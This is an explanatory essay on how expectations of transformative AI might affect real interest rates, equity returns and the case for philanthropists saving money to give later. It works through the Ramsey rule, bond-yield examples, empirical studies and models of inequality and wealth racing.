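# Real interest rates under expected transformative AI and the case for giving later

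## What is the argument for investing now and giving later?

A donor who has set aside $1 billion for charity can give it away this year, or invest it and give away a larger sum later, which is called philanthropic waiting. Suppose the donor expects AI to change the economy within ten years at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The world's output might then grow many times faster than it does now, and owners of capital might earn returns far above what investors are used to.

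Will MacAskill, a philosopher, and Tom Davidson, who studies AI and economic growth, lean towards waiting, at least for large donors. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from Forethought, the research organisation where both work, they suggest that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly expect to multiply an investment by ten to a hundred. The donor would spend most of the money during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI automates AI research and progress becomes much faster. Over ten years, a tenfold gain requires an annual return of 26%, and a hundredfold gain almost 60%. How plausible these figures are depends on which kind of return they describe.

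### Three returns that are easy to confuse

The real interest rate is the yearly return on a loan after subtracting inflation. Suppose Ann lends Ben $1,000 for a year at 5% interest and gets $1,050 back. If prices rise by 3% over that year, her $1,050 buys only about 2% more than $1,000 did when she made the loan, so the real interest rate is about 2%.

The yield on TIPS, US Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation, directly measures the real interest rate. With an ordinary bond, an economist has to estimate how much inflation investors expect and subtract it from the yield, which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) call difficult in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

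The risk-free rate is the real interest rate on an asset that investors assume will never default, which in practice means government bonds. A foundation that buys TIPS and holds them to maturity earns roughly this rate.

The return on capital across the economy is what an extra dollar of machines, buildings or software adds to output each year, after wear and tear. Say a bakery buys a $100,000 oven that brings in an extra $12,000 a year after flour and wages, and the oven loses $5,000 of its value each year. The return is then 7%. Nobody can buy the economy-wide average of such returns directly, but a fund that holds shares in thousands of companies comes closest.

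The return on AI equity is what shareholders earn, through dividends and changes in share price, from companies that develop AI or supply its chips, data centres and energy. It depends heavily on the price they paid for their shares. Shareholders can earn a poor return even if a company's profits multiply, because the price they paid may already have reflected those expected profits.

These returns are somewhat connected. Savers can choose between bonds and shares, and they usually want a higher expected return on shares because shares are riskier. The expected return on shares minus the risk-free rate is the equity premium. In the blog post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish note that the real interest rate affects the price of every asset, since investors use it to work out what future income is worth today.

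Interest rates can diverge widely from the return on productive capital, though, and Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models in which they do. In the earlier one (Maresca, 2025), they diverge because households accept a lower productive return for the strategic value of accumulating wealth. Expectations of advanced AI raise interest rates in that model well before any breakthrough. In the later model, they lower the risk-free rate. The later paper's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes growth rising from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free rate falls to near zero and the equity premium widens from 6% to over 20%.

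High economic growth doesn't guarantee the donor a high return, because returns depend on which assets the donor owns. In the same booming economy, $1 billion would still be worth $1 billion after ten years at a real return of zero, but would grow to $6.2 billion at 20% a year. The 20% is an expected return, and a premium that large normally compensates investors for taking a large risk.

### How fast is explosive growth?

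The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which adopted it in 2016. It means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complains that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. A profitable new industry or a few good years of productivity growth would not qualify.

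That definition contains no growth rate. For a number, economists mostly turn to Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, who defined explosive growth as growth of world output of 30% a year. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Because growth compounds, the gap between the two is wider than it looks:

| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output after ten years, starting from 100 |
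|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 122 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 259 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 |

An economy growing at 2% a year is about a fifth larger after a decade, while one growing at 30% is almost fourteen times its original size. Davidson's example is electrification, which took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

Chow and colleagues use the 30% threshold for aligned transformative AI, meaning AI that pursues goals compatible with human values. They define unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction. They argue that the prospect of either should raise real interest rates, because people who expect AI to make them rich or kill them have little reason to save. But a high interest rate caused by fear of extinction gives donors no reason to wait, because nobody would be left to receive the grant after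 an extinction.

### The five premises

The case for waiting needs all of the following to be true:

1. Economic growth accelerates sharply within the period for which the donor is prepared to wait.
2. The return on capital rises along with growth.
3. AI equity shares in that rise.
4. A foundation can hold enough AI equity for long enough to collect the return.
5. A dollar given later does not lose value faster than the investment grows.

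Any one of these five steps can fail while the other four hold. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The chances are not independent, so this figure only illustrates why the conclusion may not be plausible even if each step is.

Experts disagree very widely about how much AI will increase growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% in total to US output over ten years, with researchers who think growth above 30% in a single year is plausible. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Davidson gave a probability of at least 10% to explosive growth this century and at least 25% to a slowdown in which, by 2100, the economy doubles only every 50 years or so.

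The more recent argument for acceleration is about research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive work. They therefore expect total research effort to accelerate sharply once AI's contribution rivals that of humans, bringing a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They grant that fields which depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less. Turning new technology into more output would also require building factories. They think an industrial explosion would probably follow, but a donor could accept their claim about research and still doubt their claim about industry.

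Davidson uses laptops to explain why faster growth would raise the return on capital. If a billion excellent laptops went to the workers who would benefit most, output would rise. Another billion would raise it by less, and after ten billion the next batch would be almost worthless, because there would be no one left to use them. But if AI systems could do anything with a laptop that a person could, the shortage of workers would no longer limit what a new machine can earn, and investment could keep paying at a scale where it used to stop. Economists who study interest rates usually start with savers instead, using an equation called the Ramsey rule, and also conclude that faster growth means higher returns. The laptop argument assumes, however, that AI replaces workers almost everywhere. If some other input stays scarce, such as land or permits to build power stations, its owners could take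 much of the gain.

AI shares may not earn high returns even if AI succeeds. A share is a claim on future profits, and investors discount those profits at the going rate of return. At 5% a year, $100 of profit ten years from now is worth $61 today. At 30%, it is worth about $7, so a company's distant profits would have to be more than eight times larger to support the same share price. Chow and colleagues conclude that faster growth could raise or lower share prices, depending on how strongly people prefer to keep their consumption steady over time. Share prices may also already reflect the expected boom. MacAskill and Davidson think they do not, but if they are wrong, a donor could be right about AI and still earn an ordinary return.

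Investing to give later also requires someone to hold the shares through crashes and under whatever rules apply. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading and closed at $87.64 on its third, a fall of more than a fifth. A foundation's trustees might not stay calm through many weeks like that with most of the endowment in one company. US private foundations also generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which leaves less to compound.

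The last premise, which may be the weakest, is about how much good later giving does rather than about finance. Let R be the factor by which the investment grows, and V the good that a later dollar does compared with a dollar today. Waiting does more good than giving now only if R × V is greater than 1. With a tenfold return, a later dollar has to do more than a tenth as much good as a present one. This may be harder to satisfy than it sounds, because other donors may also be giving much more by then.

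*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from the charitable funding platform Manifund, gives the example of a donor with $1 billion who could supply half of all philanthropic funding in a given year. If the donor waits, the $1 billion, invested in AI shares, grows to $10 billion. But other people's future giving, $100 billion a year, is also in AI shares and grows tenfold to $1 trillion. The donor's share of the total falls from a half to about a hundredth. Since everyone's money grows at the same rate, the whole loss comes from other donors starting to give.

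If the good a donor does is proportional to that share, waiting is a very bad choice. But that is a strong assumption. It may be roughly right for a small field where a few projects need money, such as early AI safety research. It seems much less accurate for malaria nets, because a net protects a child just as well when other donors are rich, as long as some children still lack nets.

Progress could also lower V. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, argues in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that a world of abundance may have fewer causes that need charity, which strengthens the case for spending now. MacAskill and Davidson take that possibility seriously, but they also see reasons for V to rise. An organisation that can hire AI workers no longer has to spend years recruiting people, and a donor who adapts faster than large institutions might find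 extraordinary bargains for a while. If they are right, V could exceed 1, and giving later would do more good even if the money earned no investment return.

### Who faces the choice in 2026

Most of the real donors already hold their wealth in shares of AI developers, unlike the imaginary donor, who started with $1 billion and no particular investments. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, held about 26% of the company in October 2025, along with rights to further shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Other such donors are Anthropic's cofounders and employees, and a Public Benefit Fund to which Anthropic has contributed stock. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told the Asterisk audience in July that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors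 together might have $400 billion for philanthropy, a sum that depends on the valuations of two potentially volatile companies.

These holders can wait by doing nothing, because they already own the AI equity that the argument recommends. To give on a large scale, they would have to sell it or hand it over. Their fortunes also rise and fall together, so if AI shares multiply by ten, all of them will have ten times as much to give in the same few years. MacAskill and his critics at Manifund disagreed in 2026 about how much such donors should spend before 2030. Some could not spend much yet. Canelakes reports that most holders of Anthropic stock are barred from selling for up to 180 days after the listing, and the cofounders for up to a year, with an earlier release for some of their shares. The cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal stakes, but the company describes those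 pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable.

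## Why would expected growth raise real interest rates, and has it done so before?

A donor who waits is counting on capital to earn more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one. The standard economic reason to expect this is that an extra dollar matters little to people who are about to become much richer. Frank Ramsey worked out the mathematics in 1928. The evidence that real economies behave this way is more recent and much less clear.

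### The saver's side

Suppose Ann spends $50,000 this year and knows that she will spend $65,000 next year, because incomes everywhere are growing by 30%. An extra dollar will benefit her less next year, when she has more to spend. Economists call the benefit of one more unit of consumption its marginal utility, and commonly assume that it halves when consumption doubles. Next year's dollar is then worth 1/1.3 of today's, or 77%, so Ann needs $1.30 back for each dollar she lends. She would also rather have a benefit sooner than later. If this pure time preference is 1% a year, she needs about $1.31. At any interest rate below about 31%, she would rather spend the money than lend it, and might borrow more.

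Everyone else is in Ann's position, and they cannot all borrow, because every loan needs a lender. The world as a whole also cannot consume goods before they are produced. So the interest rate rises until people are content to spend no more than the economy produces now.

To put this more generally, let u′(c) be the marginal utility of someone who consumes c. Lending a dollar costs Ann u′(c₀) this year. Next year she receives 1 + r dollars, each worth u′(c₁) to her. She discounts that benefit for pure time preference, ρ, and for the yearly risk of human extinction, δ, since after an extinction nobody collects the debt. She is indifferent between lending and spending when

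u′(c₀) = (1 + r) × e^(−ρ−δ) × u′(c₁)

The usual choice for marginal utility is c^(−θ), where θ sets how fast it falls as consumption grows. Doubling Ann's consumption halves her marginal utility if θ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if θ is 2. Putting this into the equation gives

1 + r = e^(ρ+δ) × (c₁/c₀)^θ

Taking logarithms, and treating r and consumption growth g as continuously compounded rates, leaves the Ramsey rule:

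r = ρ + δ + θg

Chow and colleagues set θ to 1 and ρ to 1% and ignore extinction for the moment. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real interest rate of 2%, not far from the rates in rich countries in 2023. Growth of 30% gives 31%. In the historical data that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used in *AGI and the EMH*, the blog post behind their paper, real rates never went above 5%.

The answer is very sensitive to θ. Economists often quote its inverse, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, and usually put that somewhere between 0.2 and 2, which means a θ between 0.5 and 5. With ρ at 1%, the rule gives these real rates:

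| Growth of consumption | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% | 151% |

The middle row is a useful check on the bottom one. Rich countries have grown at around 2% a year for long periods with real rates far below 11%, so either θ is well below 5 or something else holds rates down. Chow and colleagues mention an estimate from mortgage borrowers that implies a θ of about 10. Under the plain rule, the real rate would then be 21% in an economy growing at 2%.

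The g in the rule is growth in consumption, while the 30% threshold for explosive growth refers to output. If the extra output in the first years of a boom went mostly into building robots and data centres, households would not be consuming much more, and they would have less reason to stop saving. The interest rate on a bond depends on how rich people expect to be when it pays out.

### Uncertainty lowers the rate

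Ann was certain of her raise, but almost nobody is certain about AI. Suppose instead that her consumption will either rise by 80% or fall by 20%, with equal chances. It still grows by 30% on average, but an extra dollar would be so valuable to her if her consumption fell that she wants to save some money in case it does. Economists call this precautionary saving.

With no time preference and θ at 1, the lowest interest rate at which Ann would lend falls from 30% to about 11%. With θ at 2, it falls from 69% to 7%. With θ at 3, it is about −6%, so she would pay Ben to hold her money even though she expects to be 30% richer.

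There is a neat formula for the case in which the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve with mean g and variance Var:

r = ρ + δ + θg − ½θ²Var

A higher θ therefore works in both directions. Doubling it doubles the effect of growth but quadruples the effect of uncertainty.

The last term hardly matters in normal times. If growth typically strays 2 percentage points from its average, the variance is 0.0004, and when θ is 2 the deduction is less than a tenth of a percentage point. If growth could easily turn out 20 points higher or lower than expected, the deduction is 8 points. Chow and colleagues accept that, for this reason, news about AI could lower real rates while raising expected growth. News is sure to raise real rates only if it makes people richer in at least one possible future and poorer in none, and many workers would not expect AI to meet that condition.

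People also face risks of their own, such as losing a job, that they cannot fully insure against. In the simplest model that includes such risks, which Chow and colleagues take from the economist Iván Werning, people save more at every rate of growth. This lowers real rates, but an extra point of growth still raises them by θ points. In some other models, the link between growth and rates disappears or even reverses, usually because the gains from AI go to people other than those who buy bonds.

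### Why extinction risk works like growth

If Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive next year, a dollar repaid then is worth 10% less to her, so she needs an interest rate about 11 percentage points higher to lend it. An extinction risk of 1% a year adds one percentage point to the real rate, as does an extra percentage point of growth when θ is 1.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) models a date after which owning assets no longer makes any difference to anyone, either because humanity has died out or because AI has made everything so abundant that nobody wants for anything. An extra dollar is useless in both cases, so both have the same effect on the price of a bond, and a high real rate would not show which one investors expected.

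Fear of a disaster that people would survive lowers real interest rates. Consumption is low after a war or a depression, which makes a bond that still pays out more valuable, so people who fear such a disaster want more bonds, and this demand pushes the rate down. People therefore have a reason to save if they expect AI to cause mass unemployment, but not if they expect it to kill everyone.

People seem to plan less for the future when they expect shorter lives. In one study that Chow and colleagues collected, people in Malawi saved more and spent more on education once AIDS treatment arrived and they could expect to live longer. Another found that people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

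These are risks to individuals, though. A person with Huntington's can stop saving without moving the world's interest rate, and may still want to leave money to their children, a reason to save that human extinction would remove. Chow and colleagues report in their blog post that they found essentially no research on how real rates respond to extinction risk, so the δ in the Ramsey rule rests almost entirely on theory.

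### The borrower's side

In the argument so far, the rate rises because people want to save less. A 31% interest rate also requires borrowers who can afford to pay it, which depends on what they can earn with the money.

The return on capital normally falls as capital accumulates, as with Davidson's billions of laptops. In a standard textbook model, output is K^⅓ × L^⅔, where K is capital and L is labour. Giving each worker eight times as much capital then cuts the return on an additional machine, before subtracting wear and tear, to a quarter of what it was. If businesses earned 12% on an additional machine before the increase, they would earn 3% after it.

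In the limiting case of the laptop argument, machines can do all of the work, including building and repairing machines. Output is then A × K, where K is the amount of capital and A is what one unit of it produces in a year. Doubling the machines doubles output, and the next machine earns as much as the last, so the return stays at A minus wear and tear however much people invest.

In such an economy, technology sets the real rate, and the Ramsey rule gives the growth that savers will support:

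g = (r − ρ − δ) / θ

With a return of 31%, a ρ of 1% and θ at 1, savers reinvest enough for consumption to grow by 30% a year. With θ at 2, they spend more of their income immediately, and consumption grows by only 15%. Growth of 30% would then require machines to return 61%. Both sides therefore match the same interest rate to each growth rate, but only the production side explains what funds the interest. That explanation holds only if machines replace labour almost completely and neither land nor electricity runs short.

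Halperin, now an economist at the University of Virginia, describes both forces in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview from March. People save less because they expect to be richer, and companies want more capital to build data centres. He cites a bond of about $27 billion that Meta issued, and thinks such borrowing is probably already pushing up interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave the same two reasons in a February speech, which Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) quote in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* Barr had raised his own estimate of the long-run real rate only modestly. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, instead expects AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would leave room for lower rates.

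### A 30-year bond and a boom in year 20

The Ramsey rule gives the interest rate for a year in which everyone knows what growth will be. An investor pricing a long-term bond today has to consider many years, some of which may contain a boom, and the bond's yield differs from the Ramsey rate by much more than one might guess.

Suppose a bond pays $1,000 in 30 years and nothing before then. We still assume that ρ is 1% and θ is 1, and we ignore extinction. If consumption grows by 1% a year throughout, the real rate is 2% every year, and the bond costs $549 today.

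Suppose instead that investors are certain that growth will jump to 30% after year 20. The rate is 2% for the first twenty years and 31% for the last ten, so the 30-year yield is the average, (20 × 2% + 10 × 31%) / 30, or about 11.7%. The bond costs only about $30 today, because its buyers will receive the $1,000 when they are much richer and value it less.

If the boom has a 50% chance, the bond's price is the average of $549 and $30, or about $290, which gives a yield of only 4.1%. The average of the two yields is higher, at 6.8%, but investors pay for what the $1,000 will be worth to them, and nearly all of that value ($274 of the $290) comes from the future without a boom.

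A faster boom would hardly raise the yield further. Even if growth after year 20 were so fast that $1,000 became worthless to everybody, the bond would still be worth half of $549, and yield 4.3%, because there is a 50% chance of an ordinary future. A 50% chance of human extinction before the bond pays out would give the same yield.

| Chance of a boom after year 20 | Price of the bond today | Yield | Highest possible yield, however fast the boom |
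|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $549 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | $497 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 50% | $290 | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| 90% | $82 | 8.3% | 9.7% |
| 100% | $30 | 11.7% | no limit |

The ceiling in the last column is the ordinary yield plus −ln(1 − p)/30, where p is the chance of a boom. It depends on θ only through the ordinary yield. The 30-year yield rises most of the way from 2% to 11.7% only if investors are nearly sure that the boom is coming, and a yield of 4% is compatible with their giving it a 50% chance.

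Comparing yields across maturities gives more information than the 30-year yield alone. In this example, a 20-year bond yields 2% whatever investors believe about year 21, because it pays out before the boom begins. In *Basil Halperin*, an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, Halperin recommends looking at the whole range of maturities because each rate reflects the growth that investors expect up to that date. With a 50% chance of a boom, the 20-year and 30-year yields together imply a rate of 8.4% for the last ten years, which is well above 2% but still far below 31%.

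A donor's return depends heavily on how the money is lent. Someone who puts $1,000 into the 30-year bond at 4.1% ends up with about $3,450 whether or not the boom comes. Someone who lends for one year at a time, each time at the new rate, ends up with about $33,000 if the boom comes and $1,820 if it doesn't. A donor who buys a long bond before a boom therefore misses the higher interest rates, but does better than the one-year lender if the boom doesn't come.

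### What the bond data show

The natural test is to compare past real rates with past growth. Governments have measured growth for decades, but the real rate depends on the inflation investors expected, which nobody recorded directly for most of history.

Chow and colleagues try to get around this in two ways. They collect yields on inflation-linked bonds, such as TIPS, from 14 countries. For a larger group, they take the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds and subtract the inflation that professional forecasters expected over the same ten years, using forecasts from Consensus Economics that cover 89 countries. Because some of these governments might have defaulted, they also subtract an allowance for that risk, based on what investors paid to insure against it. They then estimate how much higher the real rate was when forecasters expected one percentage point more growth over the next ten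 years.

These are the results in the November 2023 draft. Each cell gives the coefficients for expected growth in total output and in consumption:

| What Chow and colleagues compared | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of real rates and expected growth | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.19 and 0.19 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.99 and 0.50 | 0.42 and 0.23 |
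| Changes over two years | 0.41 and 0.44 | 0.33 and 0.28 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 and 0.63 | 0.89 and 0.82 |

All of the coefficients are positive, and nearly all are statistically significant at the 5% level. The coefficients for changes average 0.53, so a one-percentage-point rise in expected growth was associated with a rise of about half a percentage point in the real rate. If the Ramsey rule fully explained real rates, 0.53 would be an estimate of θ.

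Expected growth explains only a small part of the variation in real interest rates in most of these comparisons. When the comparison is between changes, it explains between 1% and 10% of the movement in real rates. When the comparison is between levels, it explains up to 27% of the variation for inflation-linked bonds but only about 1% for ordinary bonds.

The fitted line also puts the real rate at about −2% when expected growth is zero, whereas the plain rule puts it at ρ + δ, which should be positive. Precautionary saving could explain some of that gap, as could too large an allowance for default. Chow and colleagues trust the changes in real rates more than the levels because they measure default risk so imprecisely.

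Forecasts of growth ten years ahead are also a noisy measure of what bond investors believe. This noise makes the estimated coefficient too small, so the true link could be stronger than 0.53. But other factors could push the estimate up. For instance, general optimism could raise both growth forecasts and companies' demand for loans.

To test whether expected growth causes higher real rates, Chow and colleagues planned to study unexpected announcements of valuable patents, which should raise growth expectations for reasons unrelated to saving. Their 2023 draft lists that test as still in progress. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version again finds that medium-term real rates rise with both expected growth and subsequent growth.

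Evidence on the growth that follows looks stronger, but it contains far fewer independent observations than data points. Chow and colleagues plot real yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada against growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years, and the points slope clearly upwards. But each point shares most of its years with the next, and the four economies tend to rise and fall together. Even Britain, which has the longest record, has 20-year yields only from 1986, enough for one complete 20-year period and most of another by 2022.

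Real rates and growth also both drifted down in those decades, so they would look related even if one didn't cause the other. Besides slower productivity growth, Christensen and Rudebusch list ageing populations, cheaper machinery and heavy saving in emerging economies as reasons for rates to fall. Silicon Continent's *r without g* cites an estimate that ageing, inequality and slower growth together raised Americans' desire to hold assets by 415% of yearly output between 1950 and 2024, while the supply of assets rose by only 31%. In both accounts, slower growth is only one of several causes.

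### Why other studies found little

Andrews and Farboodi name five earlier studies that found only a modest or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. Hamilton and colleagues (2016) studied the US federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight. Lunsford and West (2019) looked at interest rates on safe US assets. Borio and colleagues (2017), at the Bank for International Settlements, used long-run data to examine why rates had become so low. Hansen and Seshadri (2013) tested the link with growth directly. Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024) went back furthest, to 1311.

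The time horizon explains part of the conflict. When a central bank raises its interest rate to fight inflation, borrowing becomes more expensive, companies and households spend less, and growth slows. High real rates then coincide with low growth, as in the US recession of 1981–82. This effect fades after some years as wages and prices adjust. A study of overnight rates can therefore find a negative link between growth and real rates even if faster long-run growth raises long-run rates. The long-run link matters more for a donor who plans to wait ten or twenty years.

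Measurement explains some of the rest. Researchers who work with ordinary bonds often estimate expected inflation from past inflation. Chow and colleagues show how this can mislead with an example from September 2023, when American inflation was falling quickly. A simple projection from the past year put inflation for the coming year at 3.7%, but professional forecasters expected 2.7%. A bond yielding 5% would have a real rate of 1.3% by the first estimate and 2.3% by the second. An error of one percentage point is about as large as the effect most of these studies were designed to detect.

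These criticisms apply better to the work on overnight rates than to that of Rogoff and his coauthors, who studied long-term rates. Earlier research by Schmelzing found that real rates had been falling for centuries. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because the period includes the industrial revolution, the benchmark for transformative AI. Growth in income per person rose from almost zero to 1% or 2% a year in the countries that industrialised, but real rates did not rise with it.

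Chow and colleagues suspect that the old figures mostly show lenders becoming less afraid of default. In Schmelzing's data, real rates jump during the Napoleonic Wars, when a government at war might well have failed to repay. Few people would take that jump as a sign of better growth prospects. Chow and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people gradually became more patient, which would lower ρ.

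Either explanation could be right. At a coefficient of 0.53, an extra 1 or 2 percentage points of growth would have raised real rates by half a point to one point, spread over several generations, and a slow decline in default risk could have hidden that rise completely. The long record is therefore weak evidence against the theory and no evidence for it. The inflation-linked data do support the theory, but they cover less than 40 years in a few rich countries.

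The United States had a smaller technology boom more recently. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, notes that output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years from the mid-1990s, up from 1.7% before. He concludes from this that real rates would have to be higher than they are now if AI brought a lasting productivity boom. But at a coefficient of 0.53, an extra 1.9 points of growth would add only about one point to the real rate, and real rates can move that far for unexplained reasons. By many estimates, the long-run American real rate has risen by about one point since 2020, and Christensen and Rudebusch could not explain most of that rise with news about AI, government debt or monetary policy.

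### From half a point to 28 points

If the 0.53 coefficient still held at much higher growth rates, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 percentage points to the real rate. With the lowest coefficient, about 0.2, the increase would be about 6 points, and with the highest, close to 1, it would be about 28.

The data contain nothing close to a 28-point increase in expected growth. Chow and colleagues dropped any case in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between two surveys, because their measures of real rates were too unreliable at such times. A jump to explosive growth would therefore be 56 times the largest change included in the main results. Chow and colleagues report that the coefficients stay positive, and mostly significant, when the dropped cases are restored. But the results still provide little evidence about how real rates would respond to so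 large a jump.

The relationship between expected growth and real interest rates could weaken for two reasons. Uncertainty would probably grow along with expected growth, and its effect rises with the square of θ. The value of an extra dollar might also fall more slowly if AI created things that people badly wanted to buy, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life. One commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that new products have slowed the fall in marginal utility in the past without stopping it, and expects the same if AI accelerates growth. That seems a reasonable guess, but past products arrived in an economy growing at a few percent a year, so the pattern may not hold if growth is much faster.

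Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that macroeconomics has no great record of precise predictions, which is why the paper relies on the direction of the effect instead of a detailed simulation. In the Mercatus interview, he said that 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates, but that 30%, or even 10%, would certainly push them up a lot.

That may be enough to tell whether markets expect a boom, but a donor deciding whether to wait also needs to know the size of the effect. If the real rate starts at 2% and growth then runs at 30% for a decade, $1 billion lent safely would become about $2.1 billion at the lowest coefficient, $4.7 billion at the average and $14 billion at the highest. A safe lender would get MacAskill and Davidson's tenfold gain only near the top of that range. Anyone who expects it at a lower coefficient is relying on shares to do much better than loans.

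## Could interest rates stay low even if growth explodes?

The Ramsey rule describes the economy as if one person owned everything, bought a single kind of good and had no one to compare themselves with. Economists have built models that drop each of these assumptions, and in some of them growth accelerates sharply while safe interest rates barely move or even fall. In those cases, a donor who held only government bonds would miss the boom, though holding shares might let them benefit from it.

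### When the people buying bonds are getting poorer

Caleb Maresca's 2026 model drops the assumption that growth makes everyone richer. Some people own risky capital, such as shares in companies that profit from AI, while others live on their wages and can't buy such assets. AI then automates most human labour, so output grows much faster while workers expect their pay to shrink. They save more in what Maresca calls "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power" (quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*). They can only put this money in safe assets, and their extra savings push the risk-free rate down to zero.

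In an invented example, Ann earns $50,000 this year but will earn only $30,000 next year, because AI will do much of her job. Ben owns the machines, which bring him $50,000 this year and $81,000 next year. Their combined income grows by 11%, the growth rate in Maresca's model. We set θ to 1 and ignore time preference and extinction.

Unequal gains alone do not break the Ramsey rule. Ann wants to save for a bad year, and Ben, who is about to be rich, wants to borrow and spend now. They agree on a loan of about $11,500 at 11%, the rate the rule gives for 11% growth. After the loan, each consumes 11% more next year than this year.

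Now suppose that Ben's income is uncertain. The machines will bring him either $109,000 or $53,000, with equal probability, which is still $81,000 on average. If Ann could buy shares in the machines, they would split the risk, and the safe rate would be about 4%. If she can only lend, Ben carries all the risk and has to repay her even in the bad year. This makes him wary of borrowing, so the rate has to fall to 0% before he will borrow the $10,000 that Ann wants to save at that rate.

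| | Safe rate | Expected return on the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's income is certain | 11% | 11% |
| Ben's income is uncertain, and Ann can buy shares in the machines | 4% | 14% |
| Ben's income is uncertain, and Ann can only lend | 0% | 16% |

Uncertainty lowers the safe rate by seven percentage points, through the precautionary saving described earlier. Barring Ann from owning shares lowers it by the remaining four. It also raises the return on the machines, because Ben is the only possible buyer and won't pay as much for their income when he has to bear all the risk.

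The gap is wider in Maresca's model, where shareholders can expect returns of more than 20% a year. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly. Investors would then get almost no warning of a boom from 30-year bond yields. The predicted fall is at least consistent with the drop in long-term yields that Andrews and Farboodi found around the release of new AI models.

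The result depends heavily on workers being unable to buy shares. Many workers in rich countries already own some through their pension funds, and each one who buys more moves the economy from the bottom row of the table towards the middle one. But most people can't buy founders' stakes or shares in unlisted companies. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a model of AI share prices, households therefore can't fully insure themselves against losing their jobs, even if they buy listed AI shares.

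Workers also need wages to save from. Once they lose their jobs to AI, they would start spending their savings, and the downward pressure on rates should ease. It would ease sooner if the government taxed the owners and supported the workers, because workers who expect support have less reason to save in a panic.

Inequality can also hold rates down through the savings of the rich. Ludwig Straub, an economist at Harvard, and his colleagues found that rich Americans put much of their savings into shares of non-financial companies. Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (2022) explains that these companies put some of their spare cash into government bonds, which lowers the cost of borrowing. If the profits from AI go to people who already save a large part of their income, this effect could grow even if workers aren't frightened.

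### When everyone races to own AI labour

A year earlier, Maresca (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In this model, AI also takes over human work, but every household can buy capital. Each household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much of the new AI labour it controls.

If a household owns capital k, and the average household owns K, its allotment of AI labour is proportional to

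(k / K)^λ

where λ sets how strongly wealth matters. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour, which exactly replaces the work it used to do. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour. At higher values, the richest households get almost all of it.

A dollar of capital therefore earns its ordinary return and also gives its owner a chance to control some AI labour. Under Maresca's settings for ordinary times, capital is worth nearly seven years of output and returns about 2.8% a year, and workers receive 64% of output. These settings imply that, with λ at 1, someone who owns $100 of capital when AI arrives would gain control of AI labour that earns about $9.50 in the first year, on top of the $2.80 from the capital itself. That income would then grow with the economy, in which productivity rises by 30% a year.

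People who buy bonds give up the chance to own more capital when AI arrives, so they will lend only at a high interest rate. With λ at 1, one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16% before AI has arrived. Higher values of λ raise them further, but each increase adds less than the one before. The initial jump is sharper if households think AI is likely to arrive within a few years.

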